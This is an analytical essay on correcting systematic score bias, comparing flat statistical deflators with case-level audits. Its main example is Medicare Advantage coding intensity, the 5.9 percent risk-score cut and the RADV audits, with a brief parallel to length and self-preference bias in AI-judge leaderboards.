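# Correcting Systematic Score Bias: Blanket Statistical Deflators versus Case-Level Audits

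## What systematic score bias is and the two ways to correct it

Systematic score bias is error that pushes scores in a predictable direction and does not average out with more data. It causes the most trouble when scores determine payment or rank, because people who can influence the scores then benefit from the error and have a reason to increase it. US health regulators and researchers who evaluate AI models have both tried to correct for it.

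The health case concerns Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join Medicare Advantage, where the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The government adjusts that amount using a risk score, a number based on the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and other factors. Insurers therefore earn more when they record more diagnoses, while doctors in traditional Medicare, who mostly bill by procedure, have little reason to record every diagnosis. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in its yearly status report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), that insurers' risk scores for 2026 will be about 10 percent higher than those of comparable patients in traditional Medicare, before any correction.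 This gap is called coding intensity.

AI evaluations often use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, because human graders are slower and cost more. But AI judges tend to rate long answers higher, so a developer can move a model up a leaderboard by making it wordier. Many judges also rate their own answers higher than those of other models.

There are two broad ways to correct systematic score bias. A statistical correction changes scores by rule, without anyone examining individual cases. A case-level audit checks an individual score or claim against better evidence, such as a medical record or a human judgment. The statistical correction takes little effort, but it applies to everyone, including honest actors, the participants whose reported scores are not inflated. An audit can spare honest actors, but someone has to review the evidence for each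 case audited.

### Systematic and random error

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when a measurement is repeated. Random error varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that its expected value is generally taken to be zero. The glossary entry *systematic error* from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, defines the term as the average of infinitely many repeat measurements minus the true value, so averaging more measurements does not remove it.

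A reported score is the sum of a true score, a bias *b* and a random error *e*. Averaging over *n* scores shrinks the typical random error in proportion to 1/√*n* but doesn't change *b*. Suppose each member's risk score has a random error of about 0.30 and an upward bias of 0.10. For a single member, the random error is about three times the bias. For an insurer with 10,000 members, the random error in the average is only about 0.003, but the bias is still 0.10. More data would make the average more precise but leave it too high by the same amount.

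A predictable bias can be subtracted once its size is known, but the size is hard to measure because no patient has a true risk score that everyone accepts. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) estimates it without such a benchmark. The paper models the risk score of patient *i* in plan *j* as *r̂ᵢ* + *αⱼ*, where *r̂ᵢ* depends on the patient and *αⱼ* on the plan's coding habits. If the private and public sectors coded alike, patients who moved between them would leave their county's average score unchanged, since switching doesn't change anyone's health. Instead, when the private plans' share of a county rose by 10 percentage points, the county's average reported score rose by 0.64 points. This implies that private plans report scores 6.4 percent higher for the same people, an estimate that required no review of medical records.

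In their model, the overpayment depends only on the difference between two plans' values of *α*, so nobody has to settle whose coding is correct, a question that tends to stall the debate. The government overpays by the same amount whether doctors in traditional Medicare record too little or insurers record too much.

### False entries and fuller counting

This kind of inflation has two sources. Some entries are false, meaning the patient does not have the condition or the medical record does not support it. Others are true but come from a more complete count of conditions than the one used to build the payment formula.

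A true diagnosis can also cause an overpayment. In an invented example, 100 patients are in traditional Medicare, and 20 of them have diabetes. Each diabetic costs $12,000 a year and each other patient costs $8,000, so the group costs $880,000. Doctors record diabetes for only 10 of the 20. An analyst who fits a payment formula to these records sees 10 diabetics at $12,000 and 90 other patients averaging $8,444, because the 10 unrecorded diabetics raise that average. An insurer then enrols the same 100 patients and records all 20 cases. Under the formula, the insurer receives $12,000 for each of the 20 and $8,444 for each of the other 80. The total is about $915,600, or 4 percent more than the patients cost, even though every diagnosis is real. MedPAC describes the same mechanism in Medicare's actual formula, whose prices come from traditional Medicare's claims.

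Auditors who check diagnoses against the medical record would find nothing wrong with that insurer. MedPAC therefore treats the overpayments such audits find as "different in concept" from payments for coding intensity. An unsupported diagnosis is an audit error, but it adds nothing to coding intensity if doctors in traditional Medicare record it just as often. Coding intensity does increase when an insurer reports a well-documented diagnosis that those doctors would have left out, even though the diagnosis passes the audit. Some diagnoses are both unsupported and extra, and the commission says the size of that overlap is unknown.

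Other sources make a similar distinction. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that higher coding intensity is not necessarily fraudulent, though fraud can contribute to it. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) separates out fraud, which it calls rightly illegal, and describes the rest as diagnoses that someone observed and documented but that did not necessarily make the patient more expensive to treat. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell without a resource-intensive audit whether a gap in diagnosis rates reflects diligent reporting or extraneous diagnoses.

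An audit against the record therefore removes false entries but leaves fuller counting in place, because the auditor checks only whether the record supports each entry. A deflator, meaning a percentage cut, reduces the effect of both without showing the regulator how much of each there was. An audit that uses a different standard can catch more. When a person grades a chatbot's answer afresh, without seeing the AI judge's verdict, comparing the two scores reveals the judge's whole error, whatever its source.

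### Four levels of correction

Corrections differ in how much they depend on what each actor did. The bluntest is a flat deflator, which cuts every score by the same percentage. Medicare's 5.9 percent cut to insurers' risk scores is the best-known example. Suppose two actors each deserve a score of 1.00, but one reports 1.00 and the other reports 1.20. The reported total is 2.20 and the correct total is 2.00, so a cut of 0.20/2.20, or 9.1 percent, restores the correct total. The honest actor ends up with a score of 0.909 and the inflating actor with 1.091.

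Average inflation of *g* calls for a cut of *g*/(1 + *g*), which is less than *g* because the cut applies to the inflated score. MedPAC calculates that a coding intensity of about 10 percent would need a cut of 9.3 percent. The formula gives 9.1 percent for exactly 10 percent inflation, and the small difference is consistent with rounding in the 10. The cut also preserves the ratios between scores, so the inflating actor still has 1.2 times the honest actor's score afterwards. Where scores decide payment, the cut still corrects the total the payer spends. On a leaderboard, a flat deflator would achieve nothing because every model would keep the same rank.

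A covariate correction applies the same formula to everyone, but the size of the correction depends on a visible trait, such as the length of an answer. If all of the extra 0.20 is associated with a measurable trait, the formula subtracts 0.20 from the inflating actor's score and nothing from the honest actor's. If only half is associated with that trait, the inflating actor ends at 1.10.

With a group-specific correction, the regulator groups actors by how much they inflate scores and gives each group its own cut. This approach is appealing because inflation varies between plans. Geruso and Layton estimated that scores were 6.4 percent higher on average than the same patients would have had in traditional Medicare, and about 16 percent higher in physician-owned plans. MedPAC has sketched a version with high, medium and low tiers. Health Affairs Forefront's *Improving Medicare Advantage by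 Accounting for Large Differences in Upcoding Across Plans* (2025) proposes cuts for each insurer, or for three buckets of insurers, that save the same total as the uniform cut. High coders then have to make up for any relief given to low coders. If that relief uses up a tenth of the savings, every other cut grows by a tenth, and an insurer due a 10 percent cut takes an 11 percent cut instead.

In the two-actor example, separate cuts of zero and 16.7 percent would pay both actors exactly 1.00. But this requires knowing which cut each actor needs, and estimates get worse as groups get smaller. Chang and colleagues tried to rank 427 Medicare Advantage contracts (bundles of plans from one insurer) using patients who had just switched from traditional Medicare, and half of the contracts had 49 such patients or fewer in the sample. Differences in local medical practice and in patients' health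 can also be mistaken for differences in coding, so a group-specific cut based on a poor estimate can penalize an insurer for having sick members.

The case-level audit examines the scores most closely, but it removes only false entries. If the extra 0.20 consists entirely of false entries and auditors check them all, both actors end at 1.00. If half of it comes from counting real cases more fully, the inflating actor keeps 1.10 and the total stays 5 percent too high, however thorough the auditors are.

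### What each correction does to the next inflated point

A flat cut can correct the current total and still leave actors a reward for inflating further. If the cut is a share *d*, each additional inflated point still earns (1 − *d*) of its old value, so the 9.1 percent cut leaves 90.9 percent of the gain. It discourages only inflation that was barely worth the effort, where finding one more diagnosis cost almost as much as the diagnosis brought in. Removing the reward entirely would require *d* = 1, which would also eliminate all payments based on the score.

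Inflating scores gains an actor less if the regulator refits the cut every year to average inflation. If the inflating actor raises its score from 1.20 to 1.30 while the cut stays at 9.1 percent, its payment rises from 1.091 to 1.182. With a refitted cut, the reported total of 2.30 requires a cut of 13.0 percent, and the payments become 1.130 for the inflating actor and 0.870 for the honest one. The gain shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04, and all of it comes out of the honest actor's payment. After the refit, an actor that accounts for a share *s* of all reported scores keeps (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) of each further inflated point. This is a real restraint on an actor with half the market but hardly any on one with 1 percent, because almost all of the larger cut then falls on others.

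Refitting therefore protects the payer's budget but leaves the actors competing for shares of it. If the honest actor gives in and also reports 1.30, the cut rises to 23.1 percent and both receive 1.00 again, minus what they spent finding diagnoses. Geruso and Layton describe the same transfer in the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges. Payments between insurers must balance there, so uneven coding moves money from plans that code lightly to plans that code heavily, at no direct cost to the public.

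If the regulator refits each group's cut to that group's own inflation, *s* in the formula becomes the actor's share of its group. An insurer alone in its group has a share of 1, so it gains nothing from further inflation once the regulator updates the cut. Broad tiers reduce the reward for inflation less, and they give insurers an incentive to stay just under the edge of the next tier.

A covariate correction, unlike a flat cut, subtracts only the estimated credit for the trait that biases the score. Suppose the score is *q* + *bL*, where *q* is quality, *L* is length and *b* is the undeserved credit for each unit of length. The evaluator estimates *b* and subtracts that estimate times *L*. Someone who adds a unit of length without improving quality then gains *b* minus the estimate, which is zero if the estimate is right. Under the flat cut, they would still gain (1 − *d*)*b*, and the credit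 for quality would shrink at the same rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied such a correction to a chatbot leaderboard, and the gap between one model's scores when told to be brief and when told to be detailed fell from 41 points to 10.

This holds only for the trait in the formula. An actor can switch to another trait that the judge or the payment formula also rewards. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, expects that if the government stopped counting Medicare diagnoses from chart reviews and home visits, insurers would probably look for other ways to capture them. The estimate of *b* can also be wrong. Some answers are long because the question required it, and a correction that treats that length as padding unfairly lowers an honest actor's score.

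Audits deter false claims through the risk of being caught and penalized. Let *v* be the value of a false claim, *p* the probability that an auditor reviews it and spots the falsehood, and *f* the fine as a multiple of *v*, charged on top of repayment. The actor keeps *v* with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise repays it and loses a further *fv*. The expected gain is *v*(1 − *p*(1 + *f*)), which reaches zero when *p* equals 1/(1 + *f*). A fine equal to the claim therefore deters fully if auditors catch half of all false claims, and a fine of three times the claim does so if they catch a quarter. With repayment alone, *f* is zero and *p* has to be 1, so auditors must review every claim and catch every false one. Otherwise a false claim remains profitable on average, because an actor who is caught only returns what it gained.

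The audit's *p*(1 + *f*) corresponds to *d* in the flat cut. Auditing one claim in eleven, with no fine, discourages a false claim as much as the 9.1 percent deflator does, but a true, well-documented claim loses nothing under the audit.

Regulators can rarely afford to review every case, but they can strengthen a limited audit in three ways. They can raise the fine, though larger fines are harsher on actors who make honest mistakes. They can extrapolate the error rate in the audited sample to all the cases it came from, so that deterrence depends on the chance that the insurer is audited rather than the chance that a particular record is reviewed. They can also target audits better. In a simulation by Chang and colleagues, auditors who followed even an imperfect ranking of contracts recovered overpayments faster than auditors who chose at random, provided average diagnosis rates were low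 and varied widely between contracts.

A more radical option is to make payments depend less on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study data that become less informative as decisions depend on them more, because people manipulate what counts. They show why a decision-maker should commit in advance to underusing such data. In the two-actor example, a payer could give everyone a fixed 0.45 plus half of the reported score. The total is again 2.00, the payments are 0.95 and 1.05, and an inflated point earns half as much as before. But an insurer whose members truly deserve 1.40 would receive 1.15, and would have good reason to avoid the sick.

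### Four questions to ask of any correction

The same four questions apply to correcting an insurer's risk score or a chatbot's win rate. Is the total right or, on a leaderboard, do the scores as a whole agree with human judgment? How does the correction affect honest actors? How much can actors still gain by inflating their scores further (residual gaming)? How much does the correction cost to run?

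Critics and defenders of the flat cut are often answering different questions. MedPAC (2022) made three complaints about Medicare's version: it was too small to fully offset coding intensity, it was unfair between insurers that code heavily and those that code much as traditional Medicare does, and it left the causes of coding intensity untouched. A larger cut would resolve only the first complaint, and it would worsen the unfairness because an honest actor loses the full cut, *d*, however large it is.

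Fiedler concedes that cuts tailored to each insurer would be better, but calls them difficult. He adds that making no adjustment wouldn't level the field either, and would only make payments less accurate on average. He is right about the total. In the two-actor example, dropping the deflator would restore the honest actor's correct 1.00 and leave its rival 0.20 ahead instead of 0.18, at a cost to the payer of 10 percent. The deflator hardly affects the honest actor's competitive position, but it reduces that actor's income considerably.

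The choice between these corrections depends more on the work each one requires than the formulas suggest. A flat cut needs one estimate and one multiplication. A covariate correction needs data on the trait and a model that someone maintains. A group-specific cut needs a defensible estimate for every group, and the insurers in the top tier will contest those estimates. An audit needs trained people to read records one at a time. MedPAC weighs feasibility and administrative burden alongside effectiveness, and it recommends combining the levels by first excluding the diagnoses that drive the gap, then applying a uniform or tiered cut to what is left.

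## Medicare's flat 5.9 percent cut to insurers' risk scores

Medicare lowers the risk score of almost every Medicare Advantage member by a flat 5.9 percent before it pays the member's private insurer. MedPAC expects the government to pay these insurers $615 billion in 2026, so each percentage point of the average risk score is worth roughly $6 billion a year.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

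The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calculates risk scores with a statistical model. In a February comment letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) explains that the agency uses claims from traditional Medicare to estimate how much each demographic trait and condition adds to a patient's yearly spending. CMS adds up the amounts that apply to a patient and scales the sum so that someone with average expected spending scores 1.0. Each of the 20 most common conditions in Medicare Advantage adds about $1,000 to $5,500 a year to the insurer's payment, with an average of about $3,400.

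KFF illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical 73-year-old man who has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1.0. If the plan codes his diagnoses as traditional Medicare would, his raw score is 1.034. CMS divides that by 1.067, to keep the average score at 1.0 in the years after it estimated the model, and then cuts the result by 5.9 percent. His final score is 0.912, and the plan receives $10,943. If the plan reviews his medical chart and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, his raw score rises to 1.220 and the payment rises to $12,911.

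Without the 5.9 percent cut, the two payments would be $11,629 and $13,721. The cut costs the plan $686 if the plan adds nothing to his record. Adding the obesity diagnosis would bring in an extra $2,092 without the cut and still brings in $1,968 with it.

Some of that $1,968 is an overpayment even if the man has the condition, because the prices for his age, diabetes and heart failure already include part of the cost of obesity that doctors in traditional Medicare did not record.

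### From 3.41 percent to 5.9 percent

Congress has required CMS to adjust for coding differences since 2010. The agency cut scores by 3.41 percent each year from 2010 to 2013. Legislation then set a minimum cut of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose gradually to about 5.9 percent in 2018. CMS can make a larger cut than the law requires, but it applied only the minimum every year from 2014 to 2026 and proposed 5.9 percent again for 2027. KFF's July 2026 brief, published after the final payment notice for 2027, still lists a larger cut among the reforms that others have proposed.

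The 5.9 percent minimum stays in force until CMS adopts a model that uses Medicare Advantage's own data on diagnoses, costs and use of care. Prices estimated from insurers' records would already reflect how insurers code, so the average gap would no longer inflate payments, but insurers that code more than their competitors would still gain.

The cut has stayed the same since 2018 even though coding intensity has changed. MedPAC estimates that the risk score inflation remaining after the cut was 2 percent in 2016 and 10 percent in 2022 and 2023, and projects about 4 percent for 2026. The yearly cost peaked at $38 billion, and MedPAC estimates the total for 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

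The recent improvement came mainly from V28, a new version of the risk model, and not at all from the flat cut. V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026, drops or reprices diagnoses that insurers report unusually often. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* warns that the fall to 4 percent doesn't mean V28 has solved the problem. Two older studies cited by MedPAC give a reason for caution. They found that insurers' risk scores grew about 1 percent a year faster than traditional Medicare's between 2008 and 2015, and a fixed percentage cut offsets a shrinking share of a gap that keeps widening.

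### What remains after the cut

MedPAC estimates that coding intensity was about 14 percent in 2024, the latest year with data, and projects about 10 percent for 2026. The projection starts from 14.7 percent for members without kidney failure, whom Medicare scores separately from members with it. For each of the next two years, the commission adds 0.7 percentage points for growth in coding and subtracts 2.9 for the phase-in of V28, which brings the estimate to 10.3 percent.

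An insurer that codes 10.3 percent above traditional Medicare has a score of 1.103 where the same patients would have scored 1.000. After the cut, the score is 1.103 × 0.941, or 1.038. This is the roughly 4 percent that remains, and MedPAC values it at $22 billion for 2026. (KFF's brief gives $28 billion for 2026, which is MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

CMS's 5.9 percent cut removes 6.5 points of the 10.3 percent coding intensity that MedPAC measures, leaving 3.8 points rather than the 4.4 that direct subtraction would give. The cut removes more than 5.9 points because CMS takes it from the insurer's higher score, whereas MedPAC measures coding intensity as a share of the traditional Medicare score. For the same reason, offsetting the full 10.3 percent would take a cut of 9.3 percent (1 − 1/1.103).

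The cut offsets coding that raises an insurer's risk scores about 6.3 percent above traditional Medicare's. If an insurer codes *g* above traditional Medicare, patients who would have scored 1.000 there score (1 + *g*) × 0.941, which equals 1.000 when *g* is 1/0.941 − 1. An insurer whose coding matches traditional Medicare's receives 5.9 percent less than the formula is meant to pay for its patients.

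The 4 percent coding intensity that MedPAC now expects to remain after the cut is less certain than it looks, because the commission recently lowered its projection for 2025 by about as much. In March 2025 it projected coding intensity of 16.4 percent for that year, and a year later it lowered the figure to 12.5 percent. Data from the first year of V28 accounted for 1.8 points of the reduction, slower growth in coding for another 1.8, and a technical revision for 0.3.

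### Which insurers gain and which lose

Few insurers code at the average rate. MedPAC compared organizations with at least 25,000 members in 2024 and found that for about half, the cut took away more than their extra coding added. These were mostly small and together covered only 16 percent of members. The other half, with 84 percent of members, still gained from their coding after the cut. Eight organizations had coding intensity averaging more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's.

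The ten largest organizations cover 81 percent of members, and their coding ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. After the cut, the lowest-coding insurer has scores 13 percent lower than its patients would have had in traditional Medicare, and the highest-coding insurer has scores 13 percent higher.

Insurers below the break-even point lose money on the coding adjustment, but Medicare's payments may still cover their patients' costs. The program also overpays because of favorable selection, which means that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. MedPAC estimates that selection will raise payments by about 11 percent, or $57 billion, in 2026. A low-coding insurer may therefore do well overall but still be at a disadvantage to competitors that code more.

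### How coding buys extra benefits and members

The way insurers fund extra benefits makes that disadvantage larger than the difference in risk scores suggests. Each year, a plan submits a bid to cover its members' standard Medicare services. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark, a local spending target that it multiplies by the plan's average risk score. A plan that bids below its benchmark keeps part of the difference as a rebate, which it can spend on benefits such as dental care or on lower charges for members. MedPAC illustrates the effect with three hypothetical plans that cover the same people at the same cost.

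| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | 3.5 stars | 3.5 stars | 5 stars |
| Monthly bid | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Risk score | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Benchmark before risk adjustment | $952 | $952 | $1,000 |
| Benchmark after risk adjustment | $923 | $981 | $970 |
| Benchmark minus bid | $23 | $81 | $70 |
| Share the plan keeps | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Monthly rebate per member | $15 | $52 | $49 |

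Plan B differs from Plan A only in recording more diagnoses. Its risk score is about 6 percent higher, but its rebate is more than three times as large. The bid takes up most of the benchmark, so a small percentage increase in the benchmark produces a large percentage increase in what is left over.

Plan Z's top quality rating earns it a higher benchmark and a larger share of the difference, but it still has $3 less than Plan B to spend on each member's benefits. Medicare intended rebates to reward plans that lower costs or improve care, but in this example a plan gets slightly more money by recording more diagnoses than by earning five stars.

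People choosing a plan see the extra benefits but not the coding that paid for them, so Plan B should gain members from the others. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts curb costs*, MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran called the result "irresistible incentives to play the game" and noted that plans have to code aggressively to stay competitive. The spread in MedPAC's data is also much wider than the six-point gap between Plans A and B.

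### The dispute over the size of the gap

Nobody can observe how traditional Medicare's doctors would have coded an insurer's members, so every estimate of coding intensity depends on an assumption about how sick those members are. MedPAC assumes that groups are equally sick on average if they have the same mix of age, sex, institutional residence and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. MedPAC attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding.

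For 2024, the commission first compared Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare members whose scores depend on recorded diagnoses. After it weighted both groups to the same mix of Medicaid and institutional status, their average scores were 1.186 and 1.028, a ratio of 1.153. It then scored both groups with a model that uses only demographic traits. Those averages were 1.004 and 1.005, so the insurers' members looked very slightly cheaper to treat. Dividing 1.153 by the ratio of the demographic scores, 0.999, gives 1.154, or coding intensity of 15.4 percent. Including new members, who have no diagnosis-based scores for an insurer to inflate, lowers the estimate to 14.7 percent.

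This method counts some illness as coding if insurers' members are sicker than their demographics suggest, and misses some coding if they are healthier. MedPAC tested the method by adding race and the reason each person first qualified for Medicare. The largest change in any version was a 0.7-point increase in estimated coding intensity. But the added traits are also demographic, so the test can't rule out a difference in health that none of them captures.

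Laboratory results are a better check because they don't depend on the diagnoses on claims. MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, who used test results and medical records and found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Yet Kronick and colleagues found in 2025 that insurers reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. For these conditions, the results support MedPAC's assumption of equal health well. Oseran and colleagues did find more diabetes among insurers' members, so some of the extra diabetes coding probably reflects real illness.

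*An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage* (Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, *Health Affairs Scholar*, January 2026) found that risk scores in 2022 would have remained inflated by only 1.5 to 2.0 percent after the cut, compared with MedPAC's figure of 10 percent. KFF describes the paper as an analysis by CMS staff. Its lead author, Albanese, had earlier examined MedPAC's work in *Digging into MedPAC's Medicare Advantage Estimates* (2024), when the commission put total spending on Medicare Advantage members 23 percent above traditional Medicare.

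The two figures measure different things. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the CMS analysis applied V28 to diagnoses from 2022, two years before CMS began using that model for payment. It shows what would have remained if V28 had been in force and insurers had not changed their coding. MedPAC's 10 percent is an estimate of what actually remained under the old model. Adler and colleagues add that the CMS estimate probably overstates how much V28 helps, because insurers can change their coding once the model changes.

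The two estimates mostly agree once both use V28. A remainder of 1.5 to 2.0 percent after the cut implies coding intensity of about 8 percent in 2022. MedPAC estimates that coding intensity would have been about 9 percent in 2024 if V28 had applied in full, and two more years of growth at 0.7 points a year bring that to about its 10 percent figure for 2026. KFF also attributes the difference to growth in coding between those years. The main uncertainty is whether coding will keep growing at that rate under V28, since MedPAC has only one year of V28 data so far.

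Insurers dispute the estimates more broadly. Their trade association, AHIP, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS rebutted MedPAC's 16 percent estimate by leaving the cut at 5.9 percent for 2026. That decision is weak evidence against the estimate, because CMS has used the legal minimum every year since 2014, whatever the estimates were at the time, and can choose the minimum without measuring the gap. In September 2026, MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the commission's figures at an industry forum (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

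Most independent estimates suggest that MedPAC's figures are, if anything, low. For 2021, MedPAC put coding intensity at about 13 percent, while Kronick and colleagues estimated 17.4 percent and Jacobs and Layton estimated 18.6 percent. MedPAC calls the recent outside estimates "slightly larger" than its own, but these two are four to six points higher.

The Kronick estimate adds less independent support than it seems to, because it applies the same demographic approach as MedPAC to different records. Jacobs and Layton followed people who switched from traditional Medicare into private plans. *Coding Intensity Variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto et al., 2025) adjusted for health differences between the members of different contracts, using mortality as a guide, and found coding intensity of 8.4 percent in 2014. The methods of these last two studies have different possible sources of error,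 yet both found insurers coding well above the 6.3 percent that today's cut offsets. V28 has since changed the payment model, so neither study measures the gap in 2026.

### The case for and against a larger flat cut

If MedPAC's projection is right, raising the cut from 5.9 to 9.3 percent would remove the remaining $22 billion on average, and CMS already has the authority to do it. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, Fiedler's response to CMS's yearly payment proposal, supports considering a larger cut. CMS had proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers don't link to a medical visit. Fiedler points out that this change would impose compliance costs and that insurers would recapture some of the lost revenue. A larger flat cut could lower payments without the same compliance costs.

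He also calculated that the 2027 proposals would narrow the coding gap by 2.4 percentage points, less than MedPAC's estimate of the remaining gap, so the 5.9 percent cut was probably too small. CMS later finalized the chart-review exclusion but not its proposed update to the risk model, so the shortfall is likely to be larger than his calculation implied.

MedPAC objects that a larger flat cut would take more from insurers already underpaid because of the current one and still leave the heaviest coders overpaid. The table below uses the break-even formula to show how far payment would be above or below the intended amount for insurers at different coding levels, ignoring favorable selection.

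| Coding relative to traditional Medicare | With a 5.9% cut | With a 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8% below | −13.4% | −16.6% |
| Equal | −5.9% | −9.3% |
| 6.3% above | 0% | −3.6% |
| 10.3% above | +3.8% | 0% |
| 20% above | +12.9% | +8.8% |

Under the larger cut, an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare would have to find enough extra diagnoses to raise its risk scores by 10.3 percent to break even, up from 6.3 percent. That could push some low-coding insurers to start searching for them.

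The effect on benefits could be even harsher. Suppose Plan A's and Plan B's risk scores already include the 5.9 percent cut and neither plan changes its bid. With a 9.3 percent cut, Plan A's benchmark would fall from $923 to $890, below its $900 bid. Plan A would lose its $15 rebate and have to lower its bid or charge members a premium. Plan B's benchmark would fall to $945, but it would still have a $29 rebate.

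In practice, plans change their bids, and experience with V28 suggests that they can absorb much of a payment cut. Average rebates reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026, even though V28 was fully in force. KFF cites an analysis of V28's first two years in which insurers passed on 17 to 24 percent of the expected payment loss to members through reduced benefits or higher costs. Earlier research on payment changes had put the figure at about half. These are averages, and an insurer with no excess coding revenue has less money to absorb a cut.

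I find Fiedler's argument convincing on cost and MedPAC's on fairness.

A larger flat cut is the easiest way to correct the total, but it would reduce payments to roughly half of the organizations in MedPAC's data for coding that they did not do. MedPAC also gives weight to market stability, and in its letter to CMS it supports reducing coding intensity in steps, starting with measures that affect the heaviest coders most.

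### Tiered cuts and insurer-level estimates

A tiered cut would take more from insurers that have coded more heavily in the past. In MedPAC's example, a further cut of 5.8 percent to Plan B alone would lower its risk score from 1.03 back to 0.97 and its rebate to $15, the same as Plan A's.

To set such cuts, CMS would need a separate estimate for each insurer. Kronick and colleagues published estimates for 193 insurers, covering 697 contracts, in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025). They compared coding in each insurer's contracts with coding in traditional Medicare and calculated how much extra revenue the difference produced. The calculation assumes that insurers don't adjust their bids in response to coding, and the extra revenue could be higher if they do. The average risk score in 2021 was 1.26 in Medicare Advantage and 1.07 in traditional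 Medicare, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*.

AJMC (2025) reports that UnitedHealth Group received 42 percent of the $33 billion in extra payments, or about $14 billion, while Kaiser Permanente's risk scores were below the industry average. A larger flat cut would lower both companies' scores by the same percentage. A tiered cut could instead recover much of the money from a few large insurers, whose size also makes their coding easier to estimate.

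Estimates for smaller or more specialized insurers are less reliable. MedPAC excludes plans for people with particular chronic conditions and organizations with fewer than 25,000 members from its comparison of insurers. A tiered system would need some rule for these groups. The method used by Curto and colleagues could help because it accounts for differences in health between contracts.

CMS would also have to decide whether to set tiers by contract or by parent company. If it set them by contract, an insurer might move members out of a heavily coded contract into one with a smaller cut. Setting tiers by company would remove that option, but a lightly coded contract would then receive the same cut as the company's other contracts.

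MedPAC's March 2026 report relied on risk scores from 2024, so cuts based on similar data would also lag about two years behind insurers' coding. An insurer that began coding more heavily would keep most of the gain until its tier was updated, and one that stopped would still face the larger cut until then.

Past coding can also become a poor guide when the payment model changes. MedPAC identified three organizations whose coding intensity in 2024 was between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old model. Under V28, the same organizations had coding intensities of 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent. A cut of 12.8 percent would have offset their old coding almost exactly, but under V28 it would leave the first organization 12.4 percent below the intended payment and the last only 2.5 percent below. CMS could reduce this error by rescoring past diagnoses under the new model before assigning the tiers, although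 it would still have to guess how each insurer would change its coding.

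## Medicare's audits of individual diagnoses

CMS applies the flat cut without reviewing medical records, but it also checks individual diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. In a RADV audit, CMS compares the diagnoses an insurer reported for a sample of its members with those members' medical records. The insurer then repays what it received for any diagnosis the records don't support.

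CMS estimates that unsupported diagnoses cost Medicare more than $10 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over these audits. CMS has recovered very little of that money. It has audited few contracts and has collected only for the members whose records it checked.

### How an audit works

For payment years up to 2017, CMS audited about 5 percent of contracts a year. MedPAC notes that CMS has grouped contracts by coding intensity to help choose which to audit. CMS draws 201 members from each chosen contract, divided among people with low, medium and high risk scores. Only members with at least one diagnosis that raises the payment are worth auditing, and nearly 70 percent of members had one in 2022.

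A diagnosis passes the audit if it came from a hospital stay, an outpatient hospital visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician, and if the medical record contains evidence for it. The auditor sees only the record, so a correct diagnosis of arthritis can fail because the doctor kept poor notes. An honest insurer then loses money it needed for the patient's care.

When a patient's medical record doesn't support a diagnosis, CMS recalculates the payment without it. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of an 80-year-old man whose age and sex contribute 0.556 to his risk score, diabetes 0.105 and rheumatoid arthritis 0.421, for a total of 1.082. If his record doesn't support the arthritis, his score falls to 0.661. With a base payment of $12,000 a year, the arthritis adds $5,052 to the payment before the flat cut and $4,754 after it. CMS adds up such errors across the sample to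 calculate an error rate and an overpayment, and the insurer can appeal.

CMS has narrowed the pool of members for its audits of 2018 and later years. It uses a statistical model to predict whose risk scores would fall most in an audit, then samples from the top tenth of members in each contract. For 2018 it also samples members whose paid diagnoses all come from chart reviews alone, a group that MedPAC puts at 2 to 3 percent of all members. The auditors should find more errors per record this way, but they can't use the sample to estimate errors among members outside the pool.

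### Small recoveries and long delays

CMS audited 37 contracts for payment year 2007. It found overpayment rates well above 10 percent in most of them, but recovered only $13.7 million. That is about $370,000 per contract, or $1,840 for each of the 7,437 people sampled. CMS then audited no payments for 2008, 2009 or 2010.

The public knows about the next round only because Kaiser Health News obtained summaries of 90 audits from 2011 to 2013 through a freedom of information request. The preliminary results showed net overpayments in 71 audits, including 23 with overpayments of at least $1,000 per person. The other 19 audits found no net overpayment, but the flat cut lowered payments to those contracts too.

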